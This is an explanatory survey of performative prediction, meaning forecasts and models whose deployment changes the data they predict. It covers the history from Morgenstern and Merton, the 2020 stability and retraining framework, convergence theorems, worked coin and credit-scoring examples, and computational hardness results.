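# Performative prediction: models and agents that change the world they were fitted to

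## What does it mean for a model to change what it predicts?

A prediction is performative when people act on it and their actions change the outcome it describes. Forecasts of traffic, credit risk, election results and prices are often performative, unlike forecasts of eclipses, because the people who respond to the forecast also produce the outcome. Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies such cases. It dates from 2020, although economists and sociologists had argued about the underlying problem since the 1920s. The name comes from the philosophy of language, in which a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologize".

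*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple hypothetical example of drivers leaving a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and the navigation service predicts that a small country road will be faster. It is faster for the first few cars, but many drivers see the same prediction and the country road fills up. The forecast is self-defeating, meaning that it turns out wrong because so many people believed it.

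A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as in credit scoring. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can't see this effect in its records, which show only that a customer with a bad score later defaulted. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict default separately for each interest rate. They see a harder problem in the applicants, who may learn what the model rewards and change their payment habits to suit it, which breaks the correlations in the old data. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Performativity is broader and includes cases where nobody is trying to fool the model, such as the drivers leaving the concert.

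Sometimes people predict an outcome in order to change it. Some US school districts, for example, predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of those students will graduate, and anyone who judges the model by comparing forecasts with outcomes will count their graduations as errors.

### An old question about public forecasts

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the result (surveyed in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public then reacts to the corrected forecast, which needs correcting in turn. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) identifies this infinite regress as the source of the belief that correct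 public prediction might be impossible.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. The initially false belief prompts behaviour that makes it true, whereas predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Merton also noticed that the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along, a difficulty that matters for anyone who learns from data. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

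A self-fulfilling forecast and one that was correct without affecting the outcome both match what happened, so another test is needed to tell them apart. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses a counterfactual. Suppose a teacher expects a student to do well, and the student does. The expectation helped cause the result if the student would have done worse had the teacher expected less. If the student would have done just as well, the expectation only reflected talent the student already had.

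In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, answered Morgenstern with a proof. All three asked whether a public forecast can still come true after the public has reacted to it. Voters who see a poll, for example, may switch to the leader or to the underdog. If p is the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the outcome that follows its publication, then the forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

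Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast, the vertical axis is the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no outcome is above 1. To draw a line between these edges without touching the diagonal, you would have to leave the square or lift the pencil. So if the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one forecast comes true. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of R.

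The proof holds even if repeated corrections never settle on a forecast. In an electorate that favors underdogs, a candidate with a published share of p might receive 1 − p. A forecast of 80% would then produce a result of 20%, and a forecast of 20% would produce a result of 80%, so correcting each forecast to match the last result would alternate between the two forever. Yet a forecast of 50% would come true. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem on this point in 1965, after the philosopher Roger Buck read it as a claim that corrected forecasts gradually converge on the public's response.

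The argument's weakest assumption is continuity. If a candidate's supporters all vote when the poll puts the candidate below 50% and all stay at home otherwise, R jumps from 1 to 0 and no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics consider continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. Jumps are easy to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of physicians who treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so that a tiny change in the score can determine whether a patient gets the treatment.

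Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 proofs show a correct forecast exists but give no efficient way to find it. John Muth nevertheless drew on those proofs in 1961 for his theory of rational expectations. The Lucas critique of 1976, that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, is a close precedent for the modern theory of performative prediction. Machine learning developed without drawing on this work, and its standard theory assumed that data come from a fixed source that no model can affect.

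### The framework of 2020

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped that assumption and kept nearly everything else. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how this setting differs from the one of 1954. A model makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the economists had a single forecast for everyone. People's features can change as well as their outcomes, and the model may be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacts to it.

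A model is a list of numbers, its parameters θ, such as the weights that a credit score gives to income and past arrears. A data point z consists of a person's features x and outcome y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that data point. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on data from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and his co-authors replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data observed after the model with parameters θ is deployed. The map contains the counterfactual that Biggs asks for, since it specifies what the data would look like under every model the institution might have chosen.

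The average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, because it makes the predictions and it also shapes the data. The decoupled risk pulls the two roles apart:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ).

This is the loss of a candidate θ′ on data that result from deploying a different model, θ. A bank estimates this loss whenever it tests a new credit score on the repayment records of customers who got loans under the old one.

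A model θ is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, meaning that no θ′ makes DPR(θ, θ′) smaller than DPR(θ, θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. If deployment does not change the data, both definitions reduce to the goal of ordinary training. Otherwise, a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

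Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The institution deploys the model, collects data and sees whether a new model fitted to those data improves on the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict the model. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every alternative model would have produced, which a single deployment does not reveal. In practice, institutions mostly retrain, repeatedly fitting a model to the latest data and deploying it. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, but whether retraining ever reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the population reacts.

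### A coin that responds to its forecast

The original paper illustrates these definitions with a biased coin. Before each toss the forecaster sees a mark x, which is either +1 or −1. The probability of heads is

1/2 + μx + εθx,

and the forecaster predicts it with the model 1/2 + θx under squared loss. The number μ is the mark's real connection with the outcome, and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. To read the coin as a loan, let heads stand for default and let x = +1 be a warning sign in the applicant's file. Then θ is the weight that the bank gives to the warning sign, and the feedback term is the extra risk that comes from charging for it.

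Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If the model had no influence, a coin with mark +1 would land heads 70% of the time, and ordinary fitting would give θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the frequency to 75%, because the feedback adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The best fit to the new data is θ = 0.25, so the model θ = 0.2 is not stable.

For the general solution, write m for the coin's tilt, so that heads has probability 1/2 + m when the mark is +1 and 1/2 − m when it is −1. The expected squared loss of a model θ is

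(1/4 − m²) + (m − θ)².

The first bracketed term is the randomness of the toss, which no forecaster can remove. The rest is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Someone who fits a model to existing data treats m as given and can only close the gap, by choosing θ = m. Since the deployed model sets the tilt at m = μ + εθ, a stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267.

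The optimal model takes into account that m moves with θ. Substituting μ + εθ for m turns the loss into

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and this is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The optimal model gives the mark twice the weight that ordinary fitting does. A larger θ makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to guess, and up to 0.4 this gain outweighs the loss from overshooting the true probability.

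Changing the sign of the feedback gives a self-defeating forecast, like the one for the country road. With a heads probability of 1/2 + 0.2x − 0.25θx, the stable model is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16 and the optimal one is 0.2/1.5, about 0.133. Both are now below the ordinary fit of 0.2.

Real prediction problems can have the same structure as the coin. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a general model with the same two ingredients, a signal that does not depend on the predictive model and a feedback term proportional to the prediction. His example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. The platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts a long watch time.

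### How strongly the data and the model react

A single number describes the feedback in the coin example. For a general population, the theory measures how far apart two data distributions are with the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein-1 distance). If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. The sensitivity ε of a distribution map is the most that the distribution can move, by this measure, per unit of change in the parameters. The coin's sensitivity equals its feedback strength, 0.25. Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.4 shifts 5% of the probability between heads and tails, which are one unit apart, so the distribution moves by 0.05, or 0.25 times the change in θ.

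Two more quantities describe the loss. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is small, a modest shift in the data has only a modest effect on how training updates the model. The original paper places the same limit on how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point from which it rises at least as steeply as a certain parabola.

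The ratio ρ = εβ/γ combines all three, and retraining is guaranteed to converge when ρ is below 1. In the coin example, β and γ both equal 2, so ρ is 0.25. The designer has some control over β and γ because they are properties of the loss function, and Farina and Perdomo note that common losses meet both conditions, if necessary with an added penalty on large parameters. But the sensitivity ε depends on how people behave, and the designer usually does not know it in advance.

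### Drift, memory and agents

Data often change for reasons unrelated to the model, and machine learning has long studied shifts from any source as concept drift. Perdomo and colleagues narrowed the subject to shifts that the deployed model causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of shift. In its setup, a share 1 − α of the data responds to the deployed model, and the remaining share α comes from an outside source that may change with the seasons, the market or the law. Suppose that half of the coin's tosses respond to the forecast, while the other half ignore it and keep the tilt of 0.2. The effective feedback falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the stable model moves from 0.267 to about 0.229. If the tilt of the unresponsive half then changes over time, the stable model changes too, and no fixed model remains stable for long.

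The 2020 framework is also memoryless, meaning that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, whatever happened in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Under that assumption, a bank could undo the effects of a bad credit-scoring model by going back to the old one, and could distinguish drift from its own influence by checking whether the old data came back. But borrowers carry a default on their record for years, and drivers who sat in a jam last week may ignore the navigation service this week. The assumption may still be a tolerable approximation for a score that a bank updates once a year.

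The assumption that deployment leaves the environment unchanged is harder to defend for a system that acts continually, such as a robot or a software agent. Such a system follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Deploying a policy can change how other people and machines behave, and the induced environment is the environment's behaviour after they react. Engineers may look for a safety certificate, which is a proof or statistical guarantee that the policy meets a stated safety condition, given a model of the environment. For a warehouse robot, the condition might be that it stays at least a metre from every worker, and the model might describe how workers walked before the robot arrived. If the workers learn that the robot always stops for them and start cutting across its path, the proof is still valid for the old walking patterns, but the workers no longer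 follow them.

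## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Suppose the forecaster in the coin example starts with θ = 0, a model that gives heads a 50% chance whatever the mark. Successive rounds of retraining give θ = 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model, θ = 0.2667. The forecaster converges to it without knowing how strong the feedback is, or even that there is any.

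If the feedback is self-defeating, the successive models are 0, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1625 and 0.1594. Each retraining now overshoots the stable model at 0.16, but the distance to it still shrinks to a quarter of its previous value.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining behaves like this whenever the population reacts weakly enough. Their theorem assumes a β-smooth and γ-strongly convex loss and a distribution map with sensitivity ε. If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, θ*, and retraining approaches it from any starting model θ₀. After t rounds, the model θₜ satisfies

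‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. Specialists in optimization call this a linear rate, which means that each round cuts the error by at least a fixed factor.

To get within a tolerance τ of the stable model, retraining needs at most about

log(‖θ₀ − θ*‖/τ) / (1 − ρ)

rounds, with the natural logarithm. For a starting distance of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5 and about 92 at ρ = 0.95. A bank that replaces its credit score once a year would wait a decade in one case and most of a century in the other. So a value of ρ just below 1 guarantees convergence in a sense that may be of little practical use.

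The designer can't lower ρ by rescaling the parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling every parameter halves the sensitivity but also changes the loss's smoothness and curvature, leaving ρ the same. The theorem also assumes an idealized institution that sees the whole distribution D(θ) after each deployment and finds the exact best fit to it.

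### How the proof works

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ has been deployed. The proof takes two models, θ and θ′, and compares G(θ) with G(θ′), which are a distance d apart. The argument is easiest to picture with a single parameter.

The loss on data from D(θ), plotted over all candidate models, forms a bowl with its lowest point at G(θ). If G(θ′) is a distance d from G(θ), strong convexity means that the slope at G(θ′) is at least γd.

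The loss on the data from D(θ′) forms a second bowl, whose slope is zero at its bottom, G(θ′). The slopes of the two bowls therefore differ by at least γd at that point, and this difference is due only to the difference between the two sets of data. By the definition of sensitivity, the data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ in earth mover's distance. By smoothness, each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most β. The slopes therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

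Putting the two bounds together gives γd ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, or

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

ρ measures how strongly the population's reaction drives successive fits apart, relative to how strongly the curvature of the loss draws them together. If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer to each other.

Convergence then follows from a theorem that Stefan Banach proved in the 1920s. A rule that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. If the first round of retraining moves the model by a distance s, the next moves it by at most ρs, the one after by at most ρ²s, and so on. The total distance can't exceed s/(1 − ρ), so the sequence must settle somewhere. There can't be two fixed points, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together.

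This proof requires smoothness only in the data, and Farina and Perdomo restate the theorem without the original paper's assumption of smoothness in the parameters. The factor ρ can't be improved under the same assumptions. In the coin example, ρ = 0.25 and the error shrinks to exactly a quarter of its previous size each round. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that some problems converge no faster than ρᵗ.

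### What happens without each condition

In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity mainly makes training faster, and a loss that is merely convex still leads to a best model. When a model changes the data it is retrained on, retraining can fail to settle without strong convexity, even if the feedback is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a linear loss, βyθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to εθ.

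Suppose β = 1 and ε = 0.001, and the deployed model is θ = 1. Every outcome is then 0.001, so a candidate model φ has a loss of 0.001φ, which is lowest at φ = −1, the left end of the allowed range. Deploying −1 makes every outcome −0.001, so the loss becomes −0.001φ and the best fit is 1 again. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The same happens for any ε above 0, because a smaller ε flattens the loss line but leaves its lowest point at an endpoint. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

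A small penalty on large parameters makes retraining converge in this example. If the designer adds 0.005φ² to the loss, then γ is 0.01, ρ is 0.1, and the best fit after deploying θ is −0.1θ. Starting from 1, retraining gives −0.1, 0.01, −0.001 and so on towards 0.

Smoothness matters for a similar reason. The second counterexample uses the strongly convex loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. The slope of the first term jumps at a kink, so no finite β satisfies the smoothness condition. With ε = 0.25, γ = 1 and C = 10, retraining alternates between 2 and −2. However small ε is, a large enough C produces the same kind of oscillation. The remaining condition is that ρ is below 1. Above 1, retraining can diverge to infinity.

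These counterexamples show that no condition can be dropped from the general theorem. Retraining can still converge on a problem that violates the conditions, as it does in several of the simulations below.

### Updating in small steps

Many systems update their model by gradient descent, adjusting it slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on recent data, and never refit it from scratch. In repeated gradient descent, the institution takes one such step, deploys the updated model, collects new data and takes another step.

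The 2020 paper proved that gradient descent also converges, but only under a stricter limit. Even with very small steps, ε had to be below γ/(β + γ), which is half the limit for full retraining when β and γ are equal. The paper left open whether small steps really were more fragile or the proof was too weak. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that the stricter limit came from the proof. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ρ is below 1 and the stable model isn't on the edge of the permitted range. When ρ is 1 or more, there are problems on which gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes.

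Gradient descent is usually slower than full retraining, however. For the coin, the theorem gives a step size of about 0.18. With that step, gradient descent starting from 0 needs 11 deployments to come within 0.01 of the stable model, while full retraining needs three. The step is smaller than this example requires, since a step of 0.5 would reproduce full retraining exactly.

### How much data, and how many deployments?

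A real institution sees a sample of people rather than the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues covered this case, but their proof works only if each sample is close to the full distribution in earth mover's distance, which is very hard to achieve when the data have many dimensions. If a data point consists of m numbers, the required sample grows like (1/(ετ))ᵐ. For a credit file with ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving the tolerance multiplies the sample needed in every round by 2,048. The proof also requires ρ to be below 1/2, and it shows only that the model will end up in a small region around the stable one.

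Gradient methods avoid most of this work because they need only the average slope of the loss, and a modest sample gives a good estimate of it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied two ways of using these methods. In greedy deployment, the institution updates the model after every data point and deploys it immediately. In lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data collected under the current model before deploying the next one.

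Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, as it would if nobody reacted to the model. The strength of the reaction affects the constant, because γ − εβ replaces the loss's curvature γ in the error bound. The number of data points needed grows with the inverse square of this difference. All else being equal, going from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.95 eventually multiplies the data requirement by 100.

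Lazy deployment uses more data but fewer releases than greedy deployment. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 data points and 10,000 releases to reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001. If the number of updates between releases grows with the square of the round number, lazy deployment needs roughly a million data points but only about 100 releases. This suits a platform that collects plenty of data but can change its model only a few dozen times a year.

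Lazy deployment also copes better with strong reactions, because the updates between two releases all use data from the same distribution. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this by estimating the mean of a bell curve that shifts by ε times the published estimate. Greedy deployment did better when ε was 0.2, but lazy deployment did better when ε was large. Lee and Zrnic extend both methods to data that also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Their guarantee for greedy deployment applies only if that drift dies down quickly enough.

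*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives full retraining a realistic sample size, which the results above did not, by changing the procedure in two ways. In each round, the institution fits a model to all the data it has collected instead of just the latest batch. At the end, it chooses at random among the models it has produced. The result is a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. With one new data point per round, the remaining gap in expected loss after T rounds is at most a constant times (1 + log T)/T, or about 0.008 times that constant after 1,000 rounds. The bound requires a strongly convex loss but puts no limit on ε.

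Farina and Perdomo's other 2026 paper addresses the slow convergence near ρ = 1. Its algorithm chooses each deployment to rule out a large share of the remaining candidate models. For a model with d parameters and a tolerance τ in the loss, it needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, and this number doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1. The algorithm returns a mixture of models, but when ρ is at most 1, averaging their parameters gives a single stable model. This result includes the case ρ = 1, which the 2020 theorem doesn't cover. However, the institution must deploy the models the algorithm chooses, including some it has no other reason to use.

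### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset on Kaggle, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The bank predicts default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of ten features into a probability. Training penalizes large weights.

Applicants can change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. After each deployment, every applicant shifts these features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds the bank's weights on them. This is the best response for someone who wants a lower predicted risk and finds large changes disproportionately hard to make. The shifts don't affect who defaults. The shifts caused by two models differ by at most ε times the difference between the models,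 so ε is also a valid sensitivity for the distribution map.

The researchers ran the simulation with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Only 0.01 satisfies the theorem's condition, because the penalty makes γ about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the limit on ε is at most 0.027. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a reduced version with two features, both open to manipulation, it converged at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the simulator with all its features and ε = 100, and found the stable model by retraining until it converged. At that setting, lazy deployment clearly outperformed greedy deployment.

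In this simulation, retraining still converged when ε was about a thousand times the theoretical limit or more. One likely reason is that the theorem counts only the curvature that the penalty guarantees for every possible data point, while the logistic loss adds more curvature once the bank averages over thousands of people. The theorem also allows for reactions in the most harmful direction, but here seven of the ten features can't change in response to the model.

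The simulation uses real data from the bank but assumes how applicants respond, so it tests the theorem rather than how real borrowers behave. Some of the settings are also extreme. The features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 100 a weight of 0.05 on open credit lines would lead every applicant to change that feature by five standard deviations.

### Measuring the reaction to predictions

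The 2020 theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. It is also odd to measure the population's reaction against the parameters, because applicants respond to their scores, and two networks with very different weights can give every applicant the same score.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) lets the distribution depend on the model's predictions. It requires the loss to be convex only in the prediction, as common losses are. Squared error, for instance, is convex in the predicted number, however complicated the network that produced it.

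In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how much the data move. The χ² divergence between two distributions takes the relative change in how common each kind of data point is, squares it, and averages. Their sensitivity, written s here, is the largest χ² divergence per unit of average squared difference between two models' predictions. Retraining converges at a linear rate if

√(Cs) · M/γ < 1.

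Here γ is the loss's minimum curvature as a function of the prediction, M is its maximum slope, and C, which is at least 1, limits how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of data point. This version assumes that blending two models' predictions always gives the predictions of another available model. A real network of limited size may not satisfy this assumption, but a weaker result still holds for squared error. The left-hand side doubles, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. This neighbourhood is smaller when the network can approximate those predictions better.

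A small shift in earth mover's distance is not enough by itself to guarantee that retraining settles. In one counterexample, the model predicts ax/s, deploying it moves everyone's feature x to sa, and the loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. If the deployed model has a = 1.5, the feature moves to 1.5s and retraining sets a to 3.75/1.5 = 2.5. Deploying that model moves the feature to 2.5s, and retraining sets a back to 1.5. A smaller s reduces how far the feature moves between deployments, but retraining still alternates between the same two values of a.

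The stricter measure, the χ² divergence, is infinite if deployment produces data points that never occurred before. This rules out some natural reactions, including those in the original credit simulation, where a finite set of applicants change their features.

Mofakhami and colleagues use a different reaction, which they call resample-if-rejected. The bank rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ. A rejected applicant then gets new values for the changeable features, copied from another person chosen at random from the data. Predictions range from 0 to 1 − δ, and the left-hand side of the condition is (1 − δ)/δ, or twice that for a realistic network. Convergence therefore requires δ to be above 0.5, or above about 0.67 for the realistic network.

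Repeatedly retraining a small network with six hidden units on the Kaggle credit data converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. The theory makes no prediction for the other two values tested, 0.1 and 0.4. However, a δ of 0.7 means that at least 70% of applicants are turned away whatever the network predicts, so the model controls only the remainder. The theory makes convergence proofs possible for neural networks, but this example satisfies the condition only because most of the reaction does not depend on the model.

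*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* takes another route to models of this kind.

### Reusing data from earlier deployments

Standard retraining uses only the latest data. Khorsandi and colleagues instead fit each new model to a weighted combination of the datasets from earlier deployments. Their method has the same stable models as standard retraining, because once the deployed model stops changing, all the recent datasets come from the same distribution.

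Their main result uses the prediction-based setting, in a version that removes the constant C from the convergence rate. They show that ordinary retraining can fail in this version once the ratio √s·M/γ exceeds 1. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit to 2/√3, about 1.155, by their analysis, if deployment changes the mix of applicants very little. They describe the gain as modest, and averaging more than two datasets has not yet given a better limit.

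The coin example suggests when old data help. Suppose the feedback is self-defeating with strength 0.9, so that the heads probability is 1/2 + 0.2x − 0.9θx and the stable model is about 0.105. Ordinary retraining swings widely, producing the successive models 0, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.182. Averaging the last two datasets gives 0, 0.2, 0.11, 0.061, 0.123 and 0.117, which settles much faster because errors above and below the stable model partly cancel. With self-fulfilling feedback, retraining approaches the stable model from one side, and older data only slow it down.

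Khorsandi and colleagues also tested the method on the credit data with the resample-if-rejected reaction, averaging over 500 runs. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to its deployment. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and some of the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Longer histories gave further but shrinking gains, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

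In the original 2020 setting, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no weighting of past datasets reduces the error faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ. At ρ = 0.95, ordinary retraining takes up to 90 rounds to shrink the error a hundredfold. Under this bound, even the best weighting of past datasets would need about seven, ignoring constants. Nobody has yet shown how much of that gap a practical method can close.

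## What happens when the model's influence is strong or abrupt?

The convergence theorem assumes that the population reacts weakly and smoothly. But many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, as do the physicians who treat only high-risk patients. Farina and Perdomo add the example of Wisconsin's public schools, which single out students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

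How much a tiny change in the model affects the distribution depends on how the scores are spread. If only a few students are near the cutoff, only a few cross it and the data shift slightly. If thousands of students have the same recorded features, they also have the same score, so a tiny change in θ can move them all across the cutoff at once. The distribution then jumps, and no finite sensitivity ε describes it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies lending, notes that cutoffs can break the sensitivity condition in this way and that few researchers have examined this.

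### A population with no stable model

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) contains an extreme example, which can be pictured as a clinic whose patients are all alike. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted risk of illness. The clinic treats everyone if θ is above 1/2 and nobody otherwise. Treatment always works and untreated patients always fall ill, so the outcome z is 0 when θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The loss is (z − θ)².

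Suppose the clinic starts with θ = 0. It treats nobody, so everyone falls ill, and the best fit to the new data is θ = 1. The clinic then deploys θ = 1 and treats everyone, so nobody falls ill, and the best fit is 0 again. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

No stable model exists because, as with the poll whose effect on turnout jumps at 50%, no prediction matches the outcome it produces. A different starting point therefore wouldn't help. The loss doesn't cause this, since β and γ both equal 2. The model at θ = 1/2 is optimal, with a loss of 0.25, but retraining would replace it immediately.

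### Strong but smooth reactions

If the reaction is smooth, the loss is strongly convex and the parameters have a bounded range, at least one stable model exists, however strong the reaction is. The pencil-and-square argument about public forecasts extends to any number of parameters. Retraining may still fail to reach a stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which deploying θ makes every outcome equal to −θ. With squared loss, ρ is exactly 1. Retraining from 0.6 gives −0.6, then 0.6 again, and never reaches the stable model at 0.

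When ρ is at most 1, a better method can find a stable model even where plain retraining would cycle. Retraining then never moves a model farther from a stable one, so the stable model must lie on the side towards which retraining moves. The forecaster can discard every model on the other side and repeat the step from the middle of the remaining region, closing in on a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters d and with log(1/τ), where τ is the tolerance, assuming that the forecaster can compute the exact best fit to each model's data.

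When ρ is above 1, retraining can move away from a stable model. For example, if deploying θ makes every outcome equal to 2θ, the model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining moves from 0.1 to 0.2. With one parameter, the forecaster can still find a stable model by looking for where the direction of retraining reverses, but nobody knows an efficient search that always works with many parameters.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

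Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem just above ρ = 1 is PPAD-hard. PPAD (Polynomial Parity Arguments on Directed graphs) is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast algorithm. A typical one is to find a dead end in an enormous building of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with no way in must eventually reach a dead end, but may pass through exponentially many rooms first.

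A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The evidence that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm is strong but conditional. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) shows that they are hard if a standard problem in cryptography is hard and a widely believed assumption about computation holds. All PPAD problems would be easy if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026, according to the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Hardness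 assumptions sometimes fail. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 of the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that certain searches are slow, though the refutation doesn't directly contradict the corresponding assumption about PPAD.

Finding a model that is stable to within τ becomes hard once ρ exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to τ. The problem is PPAD-hard for values of ρ up to 1 + τ/0.0147, or about 1.07 for τ = 0.001 and 1.007 for τ = 0.0001. It is this hard even with squared loss, a population whose response is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and parameters between 0 and 1. If ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times τ, an algorithm that Diakonikolas published in 2025 finds such a model in time polynomial in 1/τ.

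The proof shows why precision matters. Let F be a rule that turns each model into another and has a fixed point that is hard to find. Now imagine a population in which deploying θ produces the outcome

(1 − w)θ + wF(θ),

where w is small. Under squared loss, the best fit is the outcome itself, so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of F. The population mostly does whatever the model predicts, and ρ is barely above 1. But a small w also hides mistakes. With w = 0.01, a model that F would move by 0.1 moves by only 0.001 when the institution retrains, so a forecaster who tolerates changes of 0.001 would wrongly accept it.

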